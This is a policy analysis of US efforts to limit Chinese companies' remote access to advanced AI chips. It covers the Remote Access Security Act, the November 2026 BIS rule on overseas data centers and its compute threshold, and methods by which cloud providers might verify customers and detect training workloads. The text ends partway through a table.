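The best evidence for the bill is that Chinese companies have rented chips they could not buy. In a February 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and three co-signers cited Tencent's deal in Japan with the cloud company Datasection. They also cited iFlytek, which the United States has sanctioned over human rights abuses. According to the Financial Times, iFlytek gained access to banned Nvidia chips through cloud providers. The iFlytek example is stronger because the government had singled out the company by name, yet it could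 apparently still rent the hardware.

IAPS calculates that renting 670,000 H100-equivalents, King's lower limit, would increase Chinese companies' total supply of advanced computing by about 60%. Losing access to that much would seriously restrict Chinese developers even if they replaced some of it with other chips.

The letter also argues that controls on military customers are not enough. It cites a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that reviewed thousands of the Chinese military's AI contracts and found that nearly three-quarters of the suppliers were civilian companies without state ownership ties. If that is right, a cloud provider that turned away only recognizable military customers would miss many of the military's suppliers. But the contracts do not establish that these suppliers used rented American chips or needed advanced ones, so they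 support checking commercial customers carefully more than they support refusing all of them.

### The case against it

Nobody spoke against the bill in the House debate, though 22 members voted against it. House leaders had brought it up under "suspension of the rules", a procedure for bills with wide support that limits debate to 40 minutes and requires a two-thirds majority. The bill easily won that majority, but the House spent little time discussing what the definition of remote access would cover.

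The more detailed objections come from lawyers who advise cloud companies. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, a client alert on Mondaq, warns that the bill could significantly disrupt those companies' compliance work, which for nearly twenty years has been based on the premise that selling computing power is not an export. Latham & Watkins advise companies to plan for losing access to cloud services while a license application is pending. Waiting for a license would inconvenience a firm buying a machine, but it could be much worse for a firm whose product already runs on the cloud service.

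These costs depend on the rule BIS writes. A license requirement for renting a thousand AI chips to a Chinese company would affect relatively few contracts. A broad license requirement for hosted software could make providers investigate millions of customers, most of whom pay very little and pose no risk.

This worry is most serious for the House bill. IAPS supports the legislation but warns that an overly broad text could give the executive branch "sweeping authority over ordinary software services". The bill could cover even the Photoshop user from the earlier debate over cloud storefronts. Photoshop on an American server is probably an item under US jurisdiction, and a designer in Shanghai is a foreign person who reaches it over a network. The only remaining condition for requiring a license would be a finding of serious risk.

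Supporters could reply that BIS already has comparable power over physical exports and does not use it to stop most trade in ordinary goods. Some hosted software is also a sensible target. IAPS mentions, for example, electronic design automation programs, which engineers use to design chips. A rule that covered only downloads would let a Chinese chip designer use them online. That is a good reason to cover some software but a weaker reason to cover every foreign user of every program, because Congress could name the sensitive categories or adopt the Senate's limits on users and items.

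The Remote Access Security Act would be less likely to send business to foreign clouds than the 2024 proposal on identity checks, which did not cover foreign companies that rented out their own chips. The Act's controls apply to the chip, which remains subject to US law even when a foreign company owns it. American providers would still be easier to punish, so some customers might choose a foreign rival.

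### The bill in December 2026

The Senate received H.R. 2683 the day after the House vote and referred it to the Banking Committee. Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* lists no later action. The bill's supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress nearly always passes.

In June 2026, a coalition that included FDD Action asked Congress to add the Remote Access Security Act to that year's defense bill. FDD Action's (2026) summary of the coalition letter describes the act as requiring American providers to adopt "know your customer" controls. Neither version of the act contains that requirement, though BIS might impose it through its rules. Later that month, Lawler offered the House text as an amendment (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). He added a yearly Pentagon report on how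 the cyber forces of China's military use AI and American chips.

The Senate's defense bill reportedly included three other export control bills instead, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank: the AI OVERWATCH Act on chip sales, the Chip Security Act on tracking the location of chips, and the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment. Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains, Chow (2026) reported in July in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that Nvidia and its rival AMD lobbied the Trump administration to remove or soften the chip provisions.

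The prospects improved on December 3, when Senate Banking Committee Chairman Tim Scott first signaled support for the chip measures, according to a Politico story quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The AI OVERWATCH Act now also includes McCormick-backed language on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centers.

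Part of the Remote Access Security Act could therefore become law through the defense bill. Congressional leaders had not released the final bill by December 4, so it is unclear whose definition of remote access they chose. If the language covers only overseas data centers, it would give BIS firmer authority where it has already acted but would not cover the server in Virginia. Both chambers would still have to pass the bill, and the president would have to sign it.

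The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. If it has not passed H.R. 2683 by then, the bill will expire despite the large House majority that voted for it. A member would have to reintroduce it and the House would have to vote again, as happened after the 2024 version failed. The November rule would stay in force because it relies on BIS's existing powers.

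## The November 2026 rule on overseas data centers

Since November 19, 2026, companies have needed a BIS license to send advanced AI chips to a data center abroad if they know it will supply Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The requirement applies even in allied countries such as Norway and Japan. The rule also requires a license for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them.

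Under the rule, BIS regulates the shipment of a chip and later changes in how its owner uses it. The rule does not treat renting out the chip as an export, although AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the research firm's work, describes it that way. This approach let BIS act without waiting for the Remote Access Security Act, but the agency can require a license only for a shipment or a change of use abroad.

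BIS uses "super intelligence" throughout the rule to mean artificial intelligence, because of Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. The rule is therefore not limited to systems that outperform people.

### Drafting history

The administration worked on the rule for months. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* described a "cut-down AI diffusion rule" that officials might share with industry as soon as September 2026. The draft faced an old legal objection to regulating cloud computing. The technology site Gear Live wrote that BIS regulates the movement of things, and "a remote login is not a shipment." The final rule mostly avoids this problem because it covers shipments of chips to data centers.

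Two people familiar with the process said shortly before the release that Commerce was finalizing the rule, according to The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*. But when BIS announced the rule, it said that Treasury and the National Security Council, which advises the president, had written the rule and directed the work on it. Both accounts could be true if Commerce was finalizing a text that others had drafted.

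*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS did not explain the rule's authorship in its press release. Who wrote the rule makes little difference to its legal force, because BIS issued it under its own powers. Authorship could matter to companies that need to know what a sentence in the rule means, since the BIS officials who answer their questions may not have written it.

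The rule is 132 pages long, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). BIS used its exemption under ECRA to put the rule into effect without taking comments first, but the public can comment until January 19, 2027.

### What triggers a license

The new end-use control is section 744.24 of the EAR. According to Morrison Foerster, it covers advanced AI chips, the computers that contain them, and related software and technology. It also covers equipment powerful enough to meet the chip criteria, even if the EAR classify it mainly for another reason, such as encryption. It does not cover high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that chipmakers package with AI processors.

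Suppose a dealer in Taiwan sells 2,000 H100s to a Japanese-owned data center in Osaka, which has agreed to rent 1,000 of them to the Singapore subsidiary of a Shanghai company. The shipment from Taiwan to Japan is a reexport. The subsidiary's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, and 1,000 H100s have a combined TPP of about 15.8 million, above the rule's threshold of 12 million. If the dealer knows about the rental, it needs a license.

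It probably needs a license for all 2,000 chips. BIS applies the requirement to items destined for a data center that will provide a significant volume of computing to Chinese companies, so the requirement depends on what the data center does, even if some of the chips are for Japanese customers.

The rule covers "direct or indirect access", so the data center cannot avoid it by renting to a Singapore cloud company that then rents to the Shanghai company. It also covers computing supplied "to or for" a Chinese company, so it would probably apply to a contractor that trains a model on a Chinese company's behalf and then hands it over.

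The dealer must have "knowledge" of the rental at the time of the sale. As elsewhere in the EAR, knowledge includes being aware that the rental is highly probable. BIS also requires chip exporters and data centers to investigate their customers thoroughly and find out whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau owns or controls them, even indirectly. This investigation is broader than the license requirement, which depends on where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered. If three Chinese investors own a company and run it from Singapore, it may have no Chinese parent company. The dealer would have to find out about the investors, but might then conclude that it needs no license.

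Dealers also cannot rely on the EAR's usual exemption for foreign-made products that contain only a small share of controlled American content. Morrison Foerster describes the new control as a "see-through" provision, under which American chips stay covered after being built into a foreign server. When BIS rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, it kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, so chips made in Taiwan with American technology remain under US jurisdiction in Osaka.

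The new restrictions apply to data centers anywhere, but only if the customer is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Some news coverage got the location wrong. Johnson described the restrictions as applying to data centers in the embargoed countries.

### When a data center changes customers

Now suppose the Osaka data center rents all its chips to a Japanese bank. The dealer has no reason to expect any Chinese customers and ships without a license. A year later the bank leaves, and the Shanghai company wants to rent 1,000 of the chips.

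The dealer has done nothing wrong, but BIS now requires the data center's owner or operator, or any other party making the transfer, to get a license before the new customer can start. According to Morrison Foerster, the requirement applies even if the company that holds the chips had no part in the original sale, so buying used servers would not avoid it.

For large rentals to Chinese companies, BIS has in effect adopted an argument it only hinted at in 2025, that a change of user can be an in-country transfer even if the chip never moves. Putting the duty on data center operators makes sense because they know their tenants far better than dealers do.

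### How much computing the threshold allows

Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, or 15,800 each. That is very close to the 15,832 that follows from NVIDIA's specifications for the H100. Dividing the threshold by the more exact figure gives:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

Companies usually buy H100s in servers of eight. A data center could give Chinese customers access to 94 of these servers without a license under section 744.24, but a 95th would put it over the threshold.

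DeepSeek's V3 gives a sense of what that much hardware can do. The company reported 2.788 million chip-hours for training the model, which it released in December 2024. It used H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips but the same peak speed on the 8-bit numbers that V3's training mostly used. Running day and night, 758 chips supply 18,192 chip-hours a day:

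2,788,000 ÷ 18,192 ≈ 153 days

A cluster at the licensing threshold could repeat DeepSeek's training run in about five months. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips with a combined TPP of 32 million, enough to finish the run in less than two months. A data center would need a license to rent out that cluster today, but a developer willing to take longer could train the same model on a smaller cluster that doesn't require one.

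Five months is a minimum, because DeepSeek's figure excludes the experiments before the final run and a real cluster loses time to breakdowns. Nick Corvino raised the reported figure by 50% in his estimate of Chinese demand. If that adjustment is right, the same cluster would need more than seven months.

The number is much smaller for newer chips. ChinaTalk estimates that a B200 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so roughly 300 B200s would reach the threshold. Tencent's reported deal in Japan works out to $80,000 per B200, and at that price a contract of about $24 million would require a license.

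TPP takes the highest score among the number formats a chip supports, so Nvidia's GB300 scores high because it is especially fast at 4-bit arithmetic. By Nvidia's published figures, it performs about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second without sparsity, for a TPP of 60,000. Only 200 of these chips add up to 12 million. But the GB300 is about as fast as the B200 at 8-bit arithmetic, so 200 of them have the 8-bit speed of about 500 H100s. Training V3 in that format would take these 200 chips nearly eight months. The threshold therefore gets stricter in practice as chipmakers improve 4-bit performance, unless developers learn to train well in that format.

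A cluster at the threshold is much too small to train the largest models. Its peak 16-bit speed is 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. At 40% of that speed, it would need about eight months to train the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110.

The rule covers running models as well as training them. Even at a tenth of its rated speed, the same cluster could generate about 46 million 1,000-token answers a day with the 70-billion-parameter model. That is enough for a company with a modest product but not for the largest Chinese chatbots.

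The AI Diffusion Rule had an exception for what BIS considered low amounts of computing, up to 26.9 million TPP a year for each recipient, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*. That is about 1,700 H100s, more than twice the new threshold. However, the exception limited yearly shipments to a recipient, while the new threshold limits what a data center provides to Chinese companies.

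TPP also doesn't account for how long a customer rents the chips, because it measures speed. A customer that rents 700 H100s for three years gets far more computing than one that rents 1,000 for a weekend, but only the weekend rental exceeds 12 million TPP.

### One customer or all of them

BIS's explanation of the rule is unclear about whether the 12 million figure applies to each Chinese customer or to all of them together. BIS refers in one place to computing supplied to "an entity" with a Chinese headquarters or parent, and in others to "companies". The law firm Wiley's alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, uses the singular. The term "aggregate TPP" doesn't resolve the question, because "aggregate" may only mean that the TPP of the chips is added up.

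It makes a large difference whether the threshold applies to all customers combined or to each one separately. Suppose a data center in Osaka has ten unrelated Chinese customers with 100 H100s each. Together they use nearly 16 million TPP, which exceeds a combined threshold, although none of them could train a large model in a reasonable time. If each customer had 750 chips instead, the data center would provide 119 million TPP, almost ten times the threshold, but would need no license if the limit applied to each customer separately.

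The combined reading is more likely. Morrison Foerster describes the limit as applying to access at a data center, and its advice treats Chinese customers as a group: operators with several sites should consider separating the computing that serves those customers from the rest. A separate limit for each customer would be easy to evade, because a large company could rent through several subsidiaries, although BIS could respond by counting all companies with the same parent as one.

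Until BIS clarifies whether operators must combine their Chinese customers' computing when applying the threshold, a cautious operator should do so. Morrison Foerster calls the threshold and the method of adding up computing key issues for comments, and BIS could settle the question of combining customers in one sentence.

### Linked data centers

BIS counts "linked data centers" together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold just by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that linked data centers are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data so that they work as a unified whole.

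Suppose a cloud company serves Chinese customers with 500 H100s in Osaka and another 500 in Tokyo. If its software moves jobs freely between the sites, the company provides 15.8 million TPP, which is over the threshold. If the sites operate independently, each provides only 7.9 million.

Most large clouds fall in between. They often let customers copy data between regions and manage everything from one account, but the customer usually chooses where each job runs. A company could try to stay under the threshold by reserving certain sites for Chinese customers and disconnecting them from its other sites. This would make its cloud less flexible, but that may be worth it for a company with many small Chinese customers.

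### The exemption for recommender systems

The license requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or videos to show. BIS says these systems do not pose the same national security threat.

ByteDance could benefit most from this exemption, because recommendations are central to TikTok and take a great deal of computing at its scale. If ByteDance used a cluster in Norway only to recommend videos, the operator would not need a license under section 744.24, however large the cluster was.

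But the same chips can also train a language model. An operator that relies on the exemption has to know what its customer is doing and notice if that changes, which is much harder than checking where a parent company has its headquarters. The two uses may also overlap. A shop could use a language model to read product descriptions and customer reviews, then recommend products based on them. The resulting system is a recommender, but the shop could use the language model inside it for many other purposes.

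Another problem arises when a customer runs both exempt and non-exempt workloads. Suppose it rents 2,000 H100s for a recommender and 500 for a chatbot. If the exempt chips do not count toward the threshold, the chatbot falls below it. That reading seems more natural, since BIS exempts the recommender as not dangerous. But the operator would then need a reliable way to keep the customer from moving the chatbot onto the other 2,000 chips.

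### How BIS will review applications

BIS will review applications under the new end-use control case by case. In a statement welcoming the rule, House China committee chairman John Moolenaar said that America's most advanced AI chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)). His claim is stronger than the rule, which lets BIS approve a rental to a Chinese company. BIS also already considers applications to sell H200s in China.

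The combination of policies is strange. BIS presumes that it will deny a license to ship Blackwell chips to Shanghai, because they exceed the performance limits in its January 2026 policy. It also presumes denial when a Shanghai company wants chips for its own data center in Japan. But if a Japanese company owns the data center and rents the chips to the Shanghai company, BIS reviews the application case by case.

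Treating rentals more leniently makes some sense. A license for a data center can carry conditions, and BIS can refuse further shipments if the operator breaks them. The operator can also end a lease, whereas chips are hard to recover after a sale. But BIS would still have to decide which rentals are acceptable, and "case by case" gives applicants little idea of how it will decide.

Its policy on H200-class chips for China is more specific. The Federal Register notice requires exporters to certify that the United States has enough supply of the chip and that making chips for China will not take factory capacity from American customers. The recipient must have adequate security, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips' performance. The security conditions could be adapted to data centers fairly easily, but the supply condition makes less sense for chips that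 a foreign data center installed a year ago.

### Existing rentals and the 90-day deadline

Data centers that were already providing more than the threshold to Chinese companies have 90 days from November 19 to get a license if they want to continue. According to AIAIAI.FYI, the deadline is February 17, 2027.

Operators must obtain the license by the deadline, not just apply for it. The EAR generally give the government up to 90 days to decide on an application or refer it to the president, and some delays do not count toward that limit. An operator that spends December collecting documents could therefore miss the deadline even if BIS works at its normal pace.

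An operator that continues service without a license will "face future export restrictions". BIS could deny the company more American chips or put it on the Entity List, but, oddly, the phrase does not clearly make continued service a violation. BIS may have chosen this wording because its position is weak when a data center received its chips in 2025 and has had the same Chinese customer ever since. In that case, there has been no new shipment or change of user for the agency to regulate.

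The threat of losing access to new chips is still serious, because a cloud company that cannot buy them will soon have an outdated product. Many operators would therefore rather lose a Chinese customer than their chip supplier. An operator that set up a data center for a single Chinese tenant has less to lose by continuing to serve it.

The 90 days apply only to existing services. A data center that takes on new Chinese customers and crosses the threshold in December needs a license before those customers start. An existing provider that orders more chips for its Chinese customers also needs a license before the chips ship.

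The rule treats shipments already on their way separately. Morrison Foerster describes a conditional 30-day clause for qualifying shipments, and AIAIAI.FYI says these shipments can finish by December 21, 2026. Johnson wrote that companies with pending or ongoing chip sales have 90 days to obtain licenses, which seems to confuse the two periods. A dealer that relied on Johnson's account could ship chips illegally in January.

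### The license requirement for five countries

The other new license requirement depends on where the chips are going. BIS says Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". A seller now needs a license to ship advanced chips to any of these countries, or to transfer the chips between companies there. The 12-million threshold does not apply, so even a single server for a local university can require a license.

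The exemption covers companies headquartered in the United States or with an ultimate parent there. According to Morrison Foerster, these companies must be the final recipient or user of the chips, and whoever exports or otherwise moves them must file reports, which Stan says are monthly. Microsoft could therefore receive chips for its own data center in Malaysia without a destination license, while a Malaysian competitor would need one for the same chips. The exemption gives American cloud companies a clear advantage in these markets, although BIS can justify part of it because American companies are easier to investigate and punish.

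The exemption does not cover the end-use control. An American company in Malaysia still needs a license under section 744.24 if it receives chips to provide more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies. This is especially important for Oracle's cluster in Johor, which serves ByteDance.

The table applies both requirements to the rentals described earlier, as if the providers were ordering all the chips now and the customers would not use them for recommender systems. It counts a B200 as 2.5 H100s and a GB300 as having 60,000 TPP.

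| Provider and customer | Combined TPP | License because of the customer | License because of the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle for ByteDance, Malaysia | Uncertain | Yes, if above the threshold | No, if Oracle meets the exemption |
| Nscale for ByteDance, Norway | At least 79 million | Yes | No |
| Japanese cloud company for Tencent | About 590 million | Yes | No |
| Nscale for Tencent, Indonesia | About 360 million | Yes | Yes |

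The deals of known size are about 7 to 50 times the threshold. No plausible error in the chip counts or the conversion would bring them under it. The recommender exemption is the only obvious way for these providers to avoid needing a license.

The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS warned that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It might respond with import restrictions or tougher license requirements, or by lowering the country's standing in the export control system. It could also put companies on the Entity List or temporarily bar them from receiving exports. This gives governments, including those outside the five countries, a reason to police their own data centers.

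The rule also makes it harder for a company to get around the chip controls by designing its own processors. Foundries and packaging companies already had to presume that certain advanced chips were restricted AI chips unless they could show otherwise. BIS has reduced the ways to overcome that presumption, depending on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent is headquartered. Without this change, a Chinese company might have used a design subsidiary in Singapore to order chips it could not buy from Nvidia.

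### Chips that never leave the United States

BIS applies the end-use control to data centers "wherever located", but only when there is an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer. None of these happens when an American dealer sells a server to an American data center. Shipping a chip from Taiwan to Virginia is not a reexport, because the chip ends up in the United States.

A cloud company in Virginia can therefore still rent 10,000 H100s to a Shanghai company for ordinary commercial work without a license under this rule.

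Under the rule, a data center in Japan needs a license to rent 1,000 new H100s to a Chinese company, while one in Virginia can rent it 10,000 without one. This could give Chinese customers a reason to rent from data centers in the United States instead. That would have some advantages for the US government, since it could subpoena the provider and the chips could not easily go missing. But the customer could still train its model and download it, which BIS says it wants to prevent.

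### Splitting a rental among providers

A Chinese company could also stay under the threshold by renting from many providers. Suppose it rents 750 H100s from each of ten unrelated data centers in different countries, none of which has other Chinese customers. Each data center provides 11.9 million TPP, just below the threshold, but the company has 7,500 chips in total.

The company could use the sites most easily to answer questions from users, because each site can run its own copy of a model and hardly needs to communicate with the others. It could also run separate experiments at each site, or train ten small models at once.

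Training one large model across all ten would be much harder. The chips in a training cluster constantly exchange updates to the model, and connections between distant data centers are far slower than those inside a building. Some training methods exchange updates less often, but they complicate training and may make it less efficient. Splitting therefore weakens the rule more for running models than for training the largest ones.

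The provision on linked data centers may cover some of these arrangements. If the company connects its ten sites so that they share work and copy data, the sites might meet the definition even though they have different owners. But each operator might know only about its own 750 chips and so have no reason to apply for a license. BIS would need to see the contracts of several companies in several countries to notice the pattern.

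If a company runs an American developer's model in Singapore and sells access through an API, a Chinese customer that sends it prompts is in a sense using the chips indirectly. But the BIS rule is about a "significant volume of computing power", which fits renting a cluster much better than subscribing to a chatbot. A very large API customer might be a borderline case, especially if the provider reserves chips for it.

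### What the rule implies about past rentals

Morrison Foerster objects that the rule makes contestable assertions about data centers that Chinese companies rented and used remotely before November 2026. If those rentals were already illegal, companies could face penalties for business they thought BIS had permitted.

BIS writes in its explanation that sending advanced chips "for entities" with a Chinese headquarters or parent already required a license. Because "for" is broader than "to", a prosecutor could argue that a Malaysian company that bought chips to fill an order from Alibaba had bought them for Alibaba, even though Alibaba never took delivery.

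The rest of the explanation makes that reading hard to accept. BIS repeatedly calls the data center restriction "new" and put it in a new section of the regulations. Its May 2026 guidance concerned who received the chips and who owned the recipient. If a license had already been required whenever a Chinese company would use the chips, BIS would have had little reason to write section 744.24.

Some past deals are still open to challenge on other grounds. If a seller shipped restricted chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia without a license, BIS can use the headquarters test to challenge the sale. A data center with no Chinese owner could also be liable if it or its supplier knew the customer was working on weapons or for Chinese military intelligence.

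A foreign data center that bought its chips lawfully could defend an ordinary commercial rental by citing the old advisory opinions and BIS's own description of the rule as new. It would probably have to make this argument as a defense if BIS sought a penalty, because ECRA exempts BIS's export control decisions from most of the usual court review.

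## How a cloud provider can tell who is using its chips and for what

To apply the November rule, a data center operator has to know who ultimately owns each customer, how many chips the customer uses and, for the recommender exemption, what the customer uses them for. Counting the chips is easy because the operator bills for them. Tracing the owner takes some investigation. Finding out what the chips are used for is harder still, because cloud companies generally promise not to look at their customers' code or data.

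### Owners and parent companies

The 2024 proposal asked for a customer's beneficial owners, who are people, while the chip rules ask for its ultimate parent company. A provider that asks only about people can therefore miss a Chinese parent, as in the Apex example. This happens most easily when the parent has thousands of small shareholders, because no individual then owns 25% of the subsidiary and the provider may get only the name of a local director.

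Layers of companies also make the percentages misleading. If someone owns 60% of a holding company that owns 40% of the customer, their indirect stake is 0.6 × 0.4 = 24%, just under the usual cutoff, even though they may well control the customer.

BIS has another ownership test for the Entity List, which it adopted in September 2025 and soon suspended. The rule would automatically restrict any company in which listed companies together own at least 50%. For example, it would cover a company owned 30% by one listed company and 25% by another. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the rule on hold through January 10, 2027. Sellers still cannot ignore a listed company's subsidiaries. Kharon, which sells data on corporate ownership, quotes BIS as saying that dealing with "an agent, a front, or a shell company" for a listed parent would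 likely be illegal.

If a customer rents through a reseller, the provider's own records may show only the reseller. The provider can see the internet addresses people log in from, but Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) warn in *Governing Through the Cloud* that customers can falsify much of this information.

Much of the thinking about identity checks for AI computing goes back to *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023). They proposed that providers investigate only customers seeking about as much computing as the leading models of the day had required. These customers would name their directors and beneficial owners, give the owners' nationalities and government ID numbers, and explain what the computing was for. Providers would report warning signs to the government, such as unclear funding, board members with ties to a country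 of concern, or large data flows to or from such a country.

Egan and Heim wanted the government to learn who was renting chips before it decided whom to refuse. They did not propose new restrictions on Chinese companies beyond those on the Entity List.

Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* argues that identity checks would close the gap that let Chinese entities use restricted computing "undetected". That word does not fit the best-documented rentals very well. Oracle knows that it runs a cluster for ByteDance, and an operator that collects hundreds of millions of dollars in advance has probably asked who is paying. In such cases, the government would learn much more from the checks than the provider would.

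### What banks have learned

Banks have by far the most experience with "know your customer" rules. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that in 2022 financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in the United States and $274.1 billion worldwide on financial crime compliance, which covers much more than identity checks.

Banks' spending on customer checks is easier to measure than the accuracy of those checks, because nobody can count the front companies that banks miss. Shell companies remain a problem for the Treasury's financial crime unit. The Treasury planned to require companies registered in the United States to report who controls them, but has since changed those rules, as Carahsoft's *FinCEN's New BOI Rule* (2026) discusses. Such reports would help little with a customer like Apex, a Singapore company, unless it had also registered in the United States.

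Enforcement strongly affected whether banks complied. Between 1972 and 1985, regulators did not enforce the duty to report large cash transactions, and few banks reported them. Then the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, and reports rose sharply. Evasion rose too, as customers split their cash into amounts below the $10,000 reporting limit. Any published limit on computing, including the 12 million TPP threshold, gives customers the same incentive to stay below it.

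The cost of checking customers should be much easier to manage for large clusters, because a provider has few customers to investigate. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition's comments put the cost of a bank's customer review at up to $4,500. Even at that price, ten reviews would add less than 0.2% to a $24 million rental, which is near the November threshold. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers copy banks' checks on high-risk customers, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the customer's owners.

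### The checks BIS requires for chips sold to China

BIS's January 2026 policy on H200-class chips already requires fairly detailed checks on remote users. An exporter that wants case-by-case review must get a description of the buyer's "know your customer" procedures and send it to BIS. The exporter must also confirm that companies on the Entity List, military users and military intelligence users will not get remote access to the chips.

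The required list of remote users covers all the buyer's intended IaaS customers from the eight named places, regardless of the customer's size. China is one of those places, so a Chinese cloud company might have to disclose nearly every customer it plans to rent the chips to. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year and estimated that the changes would add 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or 17 minutes per application. That seems far too little time to compile a cloud company's customer list.

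The exporter must also verify that neither the buyer nor its IaaS customers will transfer model weights trained on the chips to an end user not disclosed in the application, unless BIS authorizes the transfer. Read literally, this would stop a customer from publishing its weights for anyone to download, as several Chinese developers do. The buyer and its customers must also keep prohibited military users and listed companies from using the resulting models remotely.

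The exporter has to rely on the buyer for most of this information. BIS says it will routinely verify relevant parts by any methods it considers appropriate, but it does not explain how it would check who was remotely using a data center in Shanghai.

The government has put similar terms into other chip deals. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) reports that the administration applies many of the AI Diffusion Rule's customer checks case by case. When the administration announced that it had authorized chip sales to certain Middle Eastern countries, it promised "rigorous security and reporting requirements".

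### Estimating computing from the bill

A provider knows a good deal about a job without reading the customer's files. The table uses Heim and colleagues' categories.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips, hours rented | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
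| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, training data, model settings | Normally not | The provider does not see it |

The first row is enough for a rough estimate of how much computing a customer has used:

operations = chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that the job actually achieves. Suppose a customer rents 8,000 H100s for 100 days and achieves 40% of their 16-bit speed:

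8,000 × 989.5 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 100 × 86,400 ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations

That is about four times the compute needed to train the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example. If the provider doesn't know the utilization, it can assume 100% and calculate a ceiling of 6.8 × 10²⁵ operations. This is below 10²⁶, so the provider can rule out a training run of that size in 16-bit arithmetic without knowing anything else about the job. But the H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which raises the ceiling to 1.4 × 10²⁶, so a provider that doesn't know which format the customer uses can't rule out a run of that size.

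Small differences in these assumptions change the answer a lot. Heim and colleagues estimate that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34% utilization, to reach 10²⁶ operations. At the 16-bit speed used here, those chips would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, so 38,000 would be enough.

A provider can measure utilization instead of assuming it. Counters inside each chip record how busy it is. Power draw is a rougher measure because it does not rise in proportion to the work done. Heim and Egan point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* that providers can also limit each customer's computing through their normal billing systems.

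The formula gives the customer's total compute but not how the customer used it. The 8,000 chips might have trained one large model, trained fifty small ones or run a chatbot for 100 days. Network traffic can help distinguish these uses. Machines that constantly exchange data are probably working on the same job. A large training run needs little contact with the outside internet, while a chatbot has to receive questions and send answers all day. Traffic inside a single server is less useful, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), because both training and running a large model can split the work among neighboring chips.

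### Telling training from other work

Training also produces a pattern in power use. In each step, the chips calculate together at high power, then exchange results at lower power. In a large cluster, this cycle takes about a second. Running a finished model uses power more irregularly because the load depends on when users send requests. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) describes a study of cloud data centers in which training's synchronized peaks left only about 3% of the power capacity free for additional servers, compared with 21% for running models. When training pauses, a whole facility's power use can fall to nearly its idle level within seconds, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026).

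Heim and colleagues describe a 2022 classifier, trained on records of more than 3,000 jobs from an MIT computing center, that used such signals to distinguish ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. They thought a 5% error rate might still be too high for a provider that has to report its customers to a regulator. They also doubted that the results would carry over to commercial clouds, where hardware and software vary much more.

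Three projects in 2026 went further by testing training jobs that someone had deliberately disguised.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded about 1,400 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop processor to the B200. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 and made five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work.

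*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for detecting AI training from the power readings of a whole facility. The method follows the rhythm of the training steps even as it speeds up or slows down. Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested it on simulated power data, not measurements from a real data center.

| Study | Measurement | Main result | Hardest disguises |
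|---|---|---|---|
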